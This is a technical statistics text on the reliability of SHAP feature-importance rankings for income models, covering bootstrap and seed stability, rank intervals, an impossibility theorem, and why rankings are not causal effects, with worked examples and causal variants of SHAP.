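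Conditional SHAP values are hard to estimate from income surveys because many of the predictors are categories, such as occupation, industry and region. Aas and colleagues note that categories are a particular challenge for methods that assume a distribution. The values also depend on a second model of how the predictors relate to each other, which the published ranking does not show. Two analysts who explain the same income model with different estimates of how occupation relates to education will get different conditional values, and readers will not be able to tell why from the rankings alone.

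A check that takes less work is to compute marginal SHAP values as usual, then use one method to compute conditional SHAP values for the few related predictors near the top of the ranking. In the running example, occupation ranks above education under both versions, so an analyst could publish that order without deciding which version is right. If the order of two predictors depends on the version, the ranking should show them as tied or as one group.

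## Testing whether the order survives retraining and resampling

A published ranking usually comes from one survey, one fitted model and one SHAP calculation, and repeating any of the three could change the order. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, show this for the SHAP calculation, using a model that predicts bike rentals. They kept the model fixed and averaged its SHAP values within each of 1,000 different samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4 percent of the samples and another, with month and working day in different places, in 29.1 percent.

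### Three sources of variation

| Source | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which people the survey reached | The whole analysis, on people drawn again from the survey | Seed and SHAP settings |
| Random choices in training | Training, with a new random seed | People and SHAP settings |
| Approximation in the SHAP calculation | The calculation, with new and then larger samples of coalitions and background people | Model and people explained |

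Testing each source of instability separately helps the analyst decide whether to survey more people or use more coalitions in the SHAP calculation, since neither makes up for a shortage of the other.

To test for sampling error, analysts use the bootstrap. They draw people from the survey at random, with replacement, until the resample is as large as the original. About 63 percent of respondents appear in it, some more than once. The analysts refit the model on this resample, calculate the ranking scores and repeat. As with repeated interviews, all copies of a person must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. It is quicker to keep the original model and resample only the people whose SHAP values are averaged, but this misses how the model would change if the survey had sampled different people.

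In a simulated example in *RoSHAP* (2026), a single SHAP run placed only four of the ten predictors that really affected the outcome among its top twelve, and gave almost no importance to the strongest one. Combining many refits identified the real predictors more consistently. *RoSHAP* suggests that ten refits can give a useful summary of the spread in results, with a hundredth of the computation needed for 1,000. However, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter.

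Training involves chance because gradient boosting often uses a random share of the rows and predictors for each tree, and neural networks start from random weights. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared rankings of 47 predictors across 190 pairs of seeds. It measured agreement between two top-five lists by dividing the number of predictors on both lists by the number on at least one, so lists that share four predictors score 4/6, or 0.67. The average was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a simple neural network. The tree ensembles' rankings were noisier lower down, because many predictors scored close to zero and their order was mostly chance.

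A ranking may stay the same across seeds only because training involved no randomness. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted models with different seeds but without random sampling of rows or predictors, and all 50 gave the same ranking. When they kept the seed fixed and gave each model a different 80 percent of the data, 45 pairs of predictors changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons.

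Sampling coalitions, as Kernel SHAP does, adds error to the SHAP values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that the variance of an unbiased version of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so four times as many coalitions halve the typical error. The *shapr* software adds coalitions in steps. For each person, it divides the largest standard deviation among the SHAP values by the gap between the highest and lowest values, and it stops when the median of this ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For someone whose SHAP values run from −$5,000 to +$15,000, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of $200. Tree SHAP avoids this error, as does using every coalition, which is feasible with a dozen predictors.

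The choice of background people can still matter. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used separate random seeds for training and explanation so that they could vary one at a time. On small datasets, retraining the model usually changed individual people's explanations more than rerunning SHAP with a new seed did. On two larger datasets, including income data for 45,960 people in Virginia, rerunning SHAP with 100 background people per run changed them more. A ranking averages over many people, which removes only some of this noise because each run usually compares everyone with the same background sample.

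Stable results can also be wrong. Some analysts replace the background sample with a few cluster averages, which makes repeated runs agree closely. Hwang and colleagues tested this shortcut on a credit dataset. In 78 to 90 percent of comparisons, its top three predictors differed from those calculated with the full background data by more than the study's reference level for random variation.

### From repeated runs to rank intervals

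Taking the middle 95 percent of a predictor's ranks across bootstrap runs as its interval understates the uncertainty when several scores are tied or close. Suppose ten predictors matter equally in the population. One of them will score highest in the survey by luck, and because every run draws from that same survey, it will keep ranking near the top. Its interval might be 1–4 even though all ten are tied.

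*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) found this overconfidence in a ranking of schools. Drawing smaller resamples gave more realistic intervals, which were 58 percent longer on average, and the widest covered 81 percent of all possible ranks. According to *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), the simple method fails when scores are tied and there are more than two items to rank. A valid method first finds intervals for the differences between scores, then turns those into intervals for the ranks.

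Neuhof and Benjamini apply this idea to SHAP values:

1. For each pair of predictors, subtract one predictor's absolute SHAP value from the other's, person by person.
2. Divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of people.
3. Correct for the number of comparisons. In Holm's method, with 30 comparisons and a 5 percent error rate, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/30, the next below 0.05/29, and so on until one fails.
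4. A predictor's best possible rank is one plus the number of predictors significantly above it. Its worst is the total number of predictors minus the number significantly below it.

Suppose two predictors score 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.30 across people. With 1,000 people, the ratio in step 2 is 0.03/0.0095 = 3.2, enough to separate the predictors even under the strictest threshold for 30 comparisons. With 100 people, the ratio is 1.0 and they stay tied. In simulations, the intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100 percent of the time when the target was 90, so they are wider than they need to be. The R package described in *csranks* (2024) also calculates confidence sets for ranks.

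These intervals describe one fitted model, so they reflect only the uncertainty from choosing which people's predictions to explain. To include the uncertainty from training, Neuhof and Benjamini retrained a model 10 and then 40 times on resampled data and treated each model's scores as one observation. With 10 models, much of the ranking was uncertain.

An agency that wants to know what predicts income in the population, and not just in its own model, needs more than the average of the model's absolute SHAP values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that this average is a biased estimate of the population score unless the model is unrealistically accurate. One reason is that taking absolute values counts noise in the fit as importance, as it did with the passenger ID numbers on the *Titanic*, and averaging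 over more people doesn't remove the error. The paper gives a corrected estimator with valid confidence intervals for marginal SHAP. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) does the same for conditional SHAP and explains how to adjust for comparing many predictors.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) deals mainly with randomness in the SHAP calculation. Its test compares the top predictor's score with each of the others, and corrects for the likelihood that chance helped raise the highest score. If the top predictor passes, the test moves on to second place and continues down the ranking until it reaches a place it can't confirm. A separate test checks whether the top five predictors, for example, are the right five in any order.

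One study trained neural networks on five datasets, including UCI Adult, picked 30 people from each and calculated every person's SHAP values 50 times with each of two sampling methods. It treated the most common ranking as correct and counted how often its statistical tests confirmed a wrong one, which never exceeded the chosen error rate. For more than a quarter of the people in a German credit dataset, the test at the 5 percent level couldn't confirm even which feature ranked first.

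The number of samples needed to order two scores grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Analysts can't keep sampling until the order looks significant, because repeated testing will sooner or later confirm a wrong order by chance. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms avoids this by discarding a pair's old samples before testing it again, and it draws more samples only for ranks still in doubt. For one person in the Adult data, marital status was so clearly ahead that the first 100 samples were enough, while occupation needed many more because its estimates varied so much.

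### Why equally good models disagree

Larger samples and exact SHAP values still leave one kind of instability. Suppose log income truly depends equally on highest degree and years of schooling, both on a standardised scale, with a correlation of 0.95 and an unexplained variance of 0.25. Three models fit almost equally well:

| Model | Mean squared error | Degree's score | Schooling's score |
|---|---|---|---|
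| 0.20 × degree + 0.20 × schooling | 0.25000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 × degree + 0.15 × schooling | 0.25025 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 × degree + 0.25 × schooling | 0.25025 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The second and third models rank the two predictors in opposite orders, yet their error is only 0.1 percent higher than the first model's, a difference most test sets couldn't detect. If the two predictors were unrelated, the same shift in weights would raise the error by 2 percent. The higher the correlation, the more weight a model can move between the two with little change in error, and random variation in training determines the final split.

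Gradient boosting tends to exaggerate the difference in credit between the degree and schooling. If an early tree happens to split on the degree, it removes most of the income differences that schooling could also have explained. Later trees fit only what is left, so they gain less by splitting on schooling. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes this effect and finds that averaging over independently trained models is the most effective remedy. The trees in a random forest don't depend on one another, so some rely more on the degree and others on schooling, and the credit tends to even out.

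### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues define three properties that a reader might expect of a ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives one predictor a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same whichever retrained model the analyst uses.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of predictors in order.

The theorem assumes only that, for any two predictors in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, say the degree above schooling. If it is also stable, it must keep that order for every model, including one that scores schooling higher. But a ranking faithful to that model must place schooling above the degree.

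The proof needs no other premise, and the researchers checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. It applies to any importance score, not just SHAP. But the premise already assumes that models disagree, so the practical question is when it holds. The researchers argue that it always holds when training is random and the predictors are interchangeable, though they call one step of that argument informal.

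Correlation between two predictors does not by itself make their order unstable. In loan data from LendingClub, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and their order stayed stable throughout. In breast-cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Education and occupation, which have a correlation of 0.6 in the running example, could keep a stable order if one clearly contributes more.

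The size of the imbalance depends on further assumptions. For gradient boosting with $T$ trees, Caraker and colleagues assume that a predictor's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. They also assume that the predictor chosen first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. Dividing the first number by the second gives

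$$\frac{\text{score of the predictor chosen first}}{\text{score of the other}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula grows without limit as the correlation approaches one. The ratios of split counts that they measured in simulated data were much smaller at high correlations:

| Correlation | Formula | One split per path | Three splits | Six splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
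| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide, but even that overstates its accuracy at a correlation of 0.95. In the table, trees with three levels of splits divided the credit most evenly, which supports using that depth in practice. For random forests, they argue less formally that the ratio approaches one as the number of trees grows.

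To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5 switched order in more than 10 percent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable, but this does not mean that 68 percent of rankings are wrong, because a single unstable pair is enough to count. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 predictors, which are closer in size to most income rankings, and 93 percent for those with 20 or more. In a separate experiment on the UCI Adult data, 10 of 91 pairs were unstable.

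Some of the paper's other counts overstate the effect of retraining, because each seed also changed the test set. On the breast-cancer data, keeping the test set fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

### Testing one pair with five models

Caraker and colleagues propose a test that needs only five models. Suppose an analyst trains five with different seeds and gets these scores for highest degree and years of schooling (the numbers are invented):

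| Model | Degree | Schooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | +0.03 |

The average difference is 0.008 and the standard deviation is 0.054. The test statistic divides the average by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{0.008}{0.054/\sqrt{5}} = 0.33$$

Since $Z$ is below 1.96, the analyst treats the order as unreliable. The paper also gives a formula, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, for how often a single model will reverse the average order, where $M$ is the number of models and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this pair, it gives 44 percent. The paper's example uses the German credit data and compares the applicant's type of job with whether they had a telephone. Five models gave $Z = 0.64$, for which the formula predicts a reversal rate of 39 percent, and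 the observed rate was 40 percent.

With only five models, about 12 percent of truly tied pairs would pass the test by exceeding 1.96 by chance. Reducing that to 5 percent would require a cut-off of 2.78. By the same formula, a pair with $Z$ at exactly 1.96 would still swap places in 19 percent of single models. The test therefore supports the order of the averaged scores, but someone who retrains the model once may still get the opposite order.

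### Averaging, and why it produces ties

For pairs that fail the test, Caraker and colleagues recommend a method they call DASH, which trains 25 or more models with different seeds and averages each predictor's mean absolute SHAP value across them. DASH changes only the explanation, so an agency can keep using its existing model for predictions.

If degree and schooling are interchangeable, each will rank higher equally often, and their average scores will approach the same number. Any remaining gap depends on which random seeds the analyst used, so the method reports a tie. The resulting ranking is stable but incomplete, because it doesn't put every pair of predictors in order. In practice two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst still needs a test like the one above to decide when to report a tie.

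In the main simulation, averaging 25 models brought reversals within correlated groups below 1 percent, compared with 48 percent for single models at a correlation of 0.9. Other results were less impressive. In a second simulation the rate was 3 to 4 percent, and for the two measures of tumour size it was still 29.8 percent with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models for this test, so presumably every average of 50 used the same ones and could not disagree. Their own formula for the number of models needed to keep reversals below 5 percent is

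$$M = 2.71 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. For this pair it gives about 120.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes the stricter rule of reporting that one predictor matters more than another only if every equally good model ranks them in that order. All other pairs count as incomparable. A single model that ranks a pair differently is enough to remove its ordering, so the result depends heavily on how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as equally good.

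An auditor examining a lender's model needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, rather than an average over models the lender never deployed, and a warning that retraining could change the ranking. The change can be large for individuals. In a simulation with several correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2 percent of 6,602 rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

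### A ranking with intervals

The numbers in the next table are made up for illustration. Suppose an analyst draws 200 resamples of the people in an income survey, trains a gradient-boosting model on each with a new seed, and calculates exact SHAP values with Tree SHAP. For each pair of predictors, the analyst divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gap over the 200 runs and applies Holm's correction. The analyst doesn't divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{200}$, because the spread across resamples is already the standard error for one survey, and dividing it further would make the uncertainty shrink toward zero as the number of resamples grew.

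| Predictor | Average score | Significantly above | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.24 | Education, age, tenure, industry, region | 1–2 |
| Hours | 0.22 | Education, age, tenure, industry, region | 1–2 |
| Education | 0.15 | Industry, region | 3–5 |
| Age | 0.13 | Region | 3–6 |
| Tenure | 0.12 | Region | 3–6 |
| Industry | 0.11 | Region | 4–6 |
| Region | 0.04 | None | 7 |

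Two of the seven predictors are significantly above education and two are significantly below it, so its rank interval runs from third to fifth. Its gap over age is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.015, a ratio of 1.3, which is too small to be significant. Its gap over industry is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.012, a ratio of 3.3, which exceeds the strictest threshold of about 3.0.

The analyst can report that occupation and hours are the top two predictors and that region is last, but not whether occupation ranks above hours or where age and tenure rank. Education and industry have overlapping intervals even though the test separates them, so the table needs to include the comparisons as well as the intervals. A larger survey might separate education from age, but it might never separate age from tenure if the two are nearly interchangeable. Listing them as fourth and fifth would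 then reflect chance in training.

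## Why a high rank is not an effect on income

A ranking can stay the same through retraining and resampling and still be a poor guide to how more schooling would affect people's pay. Stability tests show that similar data produce the same order, but they can't show why a predictor and income are related, because very different causes can produce identical patterns in a survey.

### Two worlds, one survey

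In the running example, the model of log income is $f = 0.1E + 0.3O$, where $E$ is education, $O$ is occupation, and their correlation is 0.6. Suppose first that these numbers describe real effects. One standard deviation of extra education then adds 0.10 to log income directly. It also raises the occupation score by 0.6, which adds another 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total effect is 0.28, or about 32 percent more income.

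Now suppose instead that half of the direct link comes from family advantage, $U$, which the survey doesn't record. Parents with money and contacts keep their children in education for longer, and they also help them to higher pay in whatever job they do. The true formula is

$$\text{log income} = 0.05E + 0.3O + 0.1U + \text{chance}$$

In the survey, people with more education have more family advantage, with $U = 0.5E + \text{noise}$. The model has no column for $U$, so its coefficient on education includes an extra 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the fitted model is again $0.1E + 0.3O$. But a programme that raises someone's education by one unit doesn't change their family advantage, so they gain 0.05 directly and 0.18 through a better occupation, a total of 0.23, or about 26 percent.

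| | Education's effect is all real | Family advantage supplies half the direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.1E + 0.3O | 0.1E + 0.3O |
| Marginal SHAP scores (education, occupation) | 0.08, 0.24 | 0.08, 0.24 |
| Conditional SHAP scores (education, occupation) | 0.14, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.23 |
| Direct effect of education | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total effect of education | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With suitable amounts of random variation in each world, the two surveys have the same averages, spreads and correlations. Everything the analyst can calculate from them is therefore the same too, including the model's accuracy on new people and the rank intervals from the bootstrap. A larger survey would only estimate the 0.10 more precisely. A programme that breaks even at a total effect of 0.25 would be worth funding in only one of the two worlds, and the ministry cannot use the fitted model to find out which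 world it is in. The survey could look the same even in a world where education has no effect on anything and family advantage produces every link.

If the survey had recorded family advantage, the model would have fitted 0.05 for education in the second world, and the difference between the two worlds would have been visible. This is a good reason to include parents' schooling and income among the predictors. Including them may still not be enough, because parents pass on things that no questionnaire covers, and the data can't show how much is still missing.

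### Credit that passes to occupation

Even if no predictor is missing, a ranking can badly understate education because occupation is one of the predictors. In the world where education's effect is all real, take a person one standard deviation above average on both. Marginal SHAP gives their occupation 0.30 and their education 0.10. But their education alone would lead us to expect an occupation 0.6 standard deviations above average, so 0.18 of occupation's 0.30 is due to their education. The ranking likewise scores occupation three times as high as education, although one more standard deviation of education raises log income by 0.28, nearly as much as the 0.30 from one more of occupation.

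This gets worse if the survey also records industry, hours and seniority, and these account for the remaining 0.10 of education's effect. Education then adds nothing to the model's predictions beyond what the job variables provide, so its coefficient and its marginal SHAP score fall to zero, although its total effect is still 0.28. Education could therefore rank first in one study and last in another study of the same people because the second included more variables about work.

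*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) tries to measure how much attribution mediators absorb in real data. It uses 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022, in which lenders turned down 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white ones. The study assumes that race affects the lender's decision through four financial measures (debt relative to income, the loan relative to the property's value, income and credit score) and may also affect it directly.

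Rajamanickam estimated the direct effect by comparing predicted refusals for Black and white applicants after giving both groups the finances typical of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The indirect effect was the change in predicted refusals when race stayed fixed and finances switched from those typical of white applicants to those typical of Black applicants. The direct effect was 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.1 to 3.6) and the indirect effect was 6.1 points (4.1 to 8.0). The largest part of the indirect effect, 2.4 points, ran through debt relative to income. SHAP values from a gradient-boosted model of the same decisions attributed only 0.8 points to race. An auditor who looked up race in that ranking would miss most of the gap, because the SHAP values attributed it to debts, credit scores and incomes.

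The SHAP figure of 0.8 lies inside the interval for the direct effect, so the study can't establish that SHAP understated that effect. An average SHAP value also shrinks when a group is small, and only 7.5 percent of the applicants were Black. The data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for refusals. As a result, the credit scores, which the study treats as a mediator, partly depend on the loan decisions themselves. The estimate also relies on comparing applicants with the same recorded finances. Unmeasured factors that affect both finances and decisions would distort that comparison, so Rajamanickam's claim that the method tolerates them is doubtful. Race plausibly affects decisions mainly through finances, but the exact split between the direct and indirect effects is uncertain.

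### A simulation with known effects

Nobody knows the true effects of predictors on real incomes, so the clearest evidence of how much SHAP values differ from true effects comes from simulations. In one simulation, from the SHAP documentation, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew their subscriptions. Dillon and colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, simulated 10,000 customers and trained a gradient-boosted model on eight predictors. They left out how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they encounter, both of which affect renewal. They then compared the SHAP values with the effects they had built into the simulation.

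| Predictor | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
| Bugs reported | None (encountering bugs lowers renewals) | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
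| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Calls lead to other interactions, which take most of the credit |
| State of the economy | Positive | About right | It is unrelated to the other predictors and to anything unmeasured |

The three highest-ranked predictors were discount, advertising and bugs reported, and the model was wrong about the effect of each. A manager who acted on the highest-ranked predictors first would have cut discounts that help and bought advertising that has no effect.

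The errors have different sources. Need for the product is an unmeasured confounder for discounts and bug reports, like family advantage in the income example. For advertising, the analyst had measured all the confounders, but the model still used advertising as a predictor because one variable that summarises usage and upgrades is simpler than two, and gradient boosting tends to produce simple models that predict well. In an income survey, a neighbourhood variable could similarly rank high because it summarises parents' income, schooling and local jobs, even if it had no effect of its own. Double machine learning, a method that adjusts for measured confounders, correctly found no effect of advertising but still estimated a large negative effect of discounts.

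Sales calls show the mediator problem. In the simulation's formula, each call adds 0.005 directly, another 0.015 through the interaction it creates, and about 0.018 by making the customer feel more need for the product, so the direct part is only about an eighth of the total. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls as the only predictor, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect because the simulation assigned the calls at random. A model of income with education as its only predictor would give 0.28 in both worlds, which is right in one and too high in the other.

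They advise keeping a related predictor in the model if it is a confounder and removing it if it is a consequence of the variable of interest. If in doubt, they recommend keeping it, since wrongly removing a confounder produces false effects, while wrongly keeping a consequence only hides or splits real ones. This caution seems misplaced for education and occupation. Schooling almost certainly affects people's jobs, and hiding two-thirds of its effect could lead a ministry to cut a programme that works.

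### How often researchers make the leap

Researchers often read SHAP rankings as facts about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or a similar method, LIME. Of these, 94 percent used SHAP and 97.8 percent drew conclusions about which predictors matter most. People and a language model each classified the papers, and the review team settled the disagreements. The team concluded that 42.5 percent of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about relationships in the data.

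The rate was 16.1 percent for the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 percent for the rest. Wang and colleagues list typical phrases, including the claim that rankings "provide policymakers with evidence for strategies to improve" an outcome. Researchers who add advice for governments to an income ranking make the same claim.

They then tested how well SHAP recovers known relationships in 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 rows each. The datasets differed in the number of predictors, the correlation between them, and the number of curved and joint effects. For each dataset, they tuned several kinds of model, kept the best, and scored its SHAP values in two ways. The direction score is the share of cases in which changing a predictor moves its SHAP value the same way as the true outcome. The strength score is the rank correlation between the model's SHAP ranking and the ranking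 from the true formula, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Both scores were high on average, but in the worst datasets the strength score fell to about 0.5. Each gain of five percentage points in accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in the direction score, but accuracy alone was not enough. The ten best models for each dataset were within three points of one another in accuracy, yet in one dataset with 20 predictors, the same predictor ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation between predictors lowered the scores most. Averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved the direction score but did not eliminate the failures.

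Agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings was a useful warning sign. Across the datasets, it had a correlation of 0.792 with the strength score, compared with only 0.088 for agreement between the models' predictions. An analyst with an income survey can check how well the rankings agree without knowing the true formula.

It has a serious limit, though. The test was about as easy as it could be. The model had every relevant variable, so there were no unmeasured confounders. The true ranking came from applying SHAP to the true formula, which credits only direct effects, so there was no penalty for crediting a mediator with the effect of its cause. In the two-worlds example, ten models that all fitted $0.1E + 0.3O$ would agree perfectly in both worlds. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations should suggest hypotheses for other methods to test, which is a fair use of an income ranking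 as well.

### Building causes into the calculation

Several researchers have tried to repair SHAP by telling it which predictors affect which. Heskes and colleagues change the value function. Instead of asking what the model predicts for people who happen to have the known values, their causal Shapley values ask what it would predict if somebody set those values:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

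In the running example, the conditional and causal versions of SHAP differ when only occupation is known. People with $O = 1$ average 0.6 on education, so the conditional version predicts 0.36. But giving someone a better job doesn't change the schooling they had before it, so in the causal version education stays at its average of 0 and the prediction is 0.30. When only education is known, both versions predict 0.28, because raising education improves people's jobs.

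| Order of adding | Education adds | Occupation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 0.28 − 0 = 0.28 | 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12 |
| Occupation first | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Education's 0.19 consists of its direct effect of 0.10 and half of the 0.18 effect that runs through occupation. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which tests its method on the UCI census income data, keeps the conditional value function but uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Here the only such order puts education first, so education gets 0.28 and occupation gets 0.12. If the model also used region, with no assumption about its place in the causal order, three of the six possible orders would remain, and occupation would follow education in each of them.

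Both methods take the direction of the arrows from the analyst. Heskes and colleagues compare four diagrams that produce exactly the same data for two predictors. These are the values for the running person under each, with education first in every pair:

| Diagram | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Education affects occupation | 0.19, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.12 |
| Occupation affects education (employers pay for courses) | 0.07, 0.33 | 0.04, 0.36 |
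| A common cause affects both | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.16, 0.24 |
| Each affects the other | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.24 |

The value for education ranges from 0.04 to 0.28 for the same person, model and survey. Marginal SHAP gives education 0.10 and occupation 0.30 in every row, and conditional SHAP gives them 0.16 and 0.24, because neither method uses a diagram. In the third row, the asymmetric method still gives education some of occupation's credit, although changing education would not change occupation there. Heskes and colleagues count this as an error, because the method cannot distinguish a common cause from mutual influence.

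Education ranks above occupation only in the first row and only with the asymmetric method, which gives education a value of 0.28, equal to its total effect. Occupation's total effect in that row is 0.30. The two total effects add up to 0.58 because both include the 0.18 that runs from education through occupation. SHAP values, however, must add up to 0.40, the amount by which this person's prediction exceeds the average. So when education affects occupation, no method that divides the prediction can give both predictors their total effects. Causal Shapley values split the shared 0.18 evenly, while the asymmetric version gives all of it to education, the earlier cause.

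Researchers disagree about whether symmetric or asymmetric SHAP values are better. Heskes and colleagues see a case for the asymmetric version when causes follow a clear order in time, as schooling and first jobs usually do, but warn that its values can change when an analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two unrelated conditions holds, and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds half the time. For someone with a prediction of 1, each condition gets a value of 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first condition to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because knowing only the first condition doesn't help predict the model's output.

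The medical statisticians van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) accept that risk in their cancer study, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. Genes affect the stage of the disease, which affects the chance of relapse, much as education affects occupation and then income. Adding genes to a model that already includes disease stage often improves it very little, but the statisticians warn against concluding that genes don't matter. They show that with two variables, the asymmetric value for genes includes the effect genes have through disease stage, as in standard mediation analysis.

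*Shapley Flow* (2020) avoids the choice by giving credit to the arrows. In the running example, education would get 0.10 along its direct arrow to income and 0.18 along the path through occupation, and the remaining 0.12 would go to the part of occupation that education doesn't explain. In the paper's census income example, three other versions of SHAP made age look unimportant for one person, but the arrows showed that age affected the prediction through several paths that worked in opposite directions. This is more useful to a ministry than one number per predictor, but the result is a diagram with numbers on it and doesn't rank the predictors.

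All these methods still explain the fitted model, so they reproduce its mistakes. In the world where family advantage accounts for half of the direct link between education and income, the model still assigns 0.10 to education. If the analyst draws an arrow from education to occupation, the causal Shapley values are again 0.19 for education and 0.21 for occupation, and the asymmetric values are again 0.28 and 0.12. The true total effect of education in that world is 0.23.

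### Age, education, seniority and salary

do-SHAP, another causal version, replaces the model's prediction with the outcome itself. Its value function is $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, the average income if somebody set the known predictors to these values. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate it with salaries. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. Age has no direct effect on salary.

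The equations treat every variable as yes or no. A quarter of employees are older. The chance of being highly educated is 25 percent for younger employees and 75 percent for older ones. The chance of being senior starts at 10 percent and rises by 25 points for older employees and 50 points for educated ones. The chance of a high salary also starts at 10 percent and rises by 50 points for educated employees and 30 points for senior ones. Someone who is older, educated and senior has a 90 percent chance of a high salary, compared with an average of 39.25 percent, and each method divides up that 50.75-point difference.

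| Method | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 31.3 | 19.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 11.5 | 20.7 | 18.5 |
| do-SHAP | 14.1 | 25.6 | 11.1 |

Marginal SHAP assigns age a value of zero for every employee because age isn't in the salary formula. Yet making everyone older would raise the share with high salaries by 40 percentage points compared with making everyone younger, entirely through education and seniority. Conditional SHAP gives age some credit, but it also treats education as evidence about age. Conditioning on someone being educated doubles the probability that they are older, from 25 to 50 percent, and so raises their expected seniority too far, since education doesn't change age. do-SHAP keeps the probability of being older at 25 percent when it sets education, so expected seniority rises only by as much as education itself would raise it.

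To calculate do-SHAP from real data, an analyst has to supply the diagram, train a model of how each variable depends on its causes, and then simulate the effect of setting each coalition's values. Before each simulation, the procedure checks whether the diagram and the data together determine the effect, and it stops with an error if they don't. In the world with family advantage, an analyst who drew the correct diagram would get this error, because family advantage is unmeasured and affects both education and income. For a ministry, this error is better than a precise but wrong number. An analyst who left family advantage out of the diagram would get no error, and education would receive 0.19, the same as in the other world.

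### Predictors that income affects

Income surveys also contain variables that income affects, and including these in a model can distort the SHAP values of other predictors. Suppose people buy more valuable houses when they earn more or inherit more. Among owners of equally valuable houses, those who inherited more needed less income to buy them. A model with both variables will therefore predict lower incomes for people who inherited more, even if inheriting has no effect on income. House value is a collider, a variable that two others affect, and holding it fixed creates an association between them.

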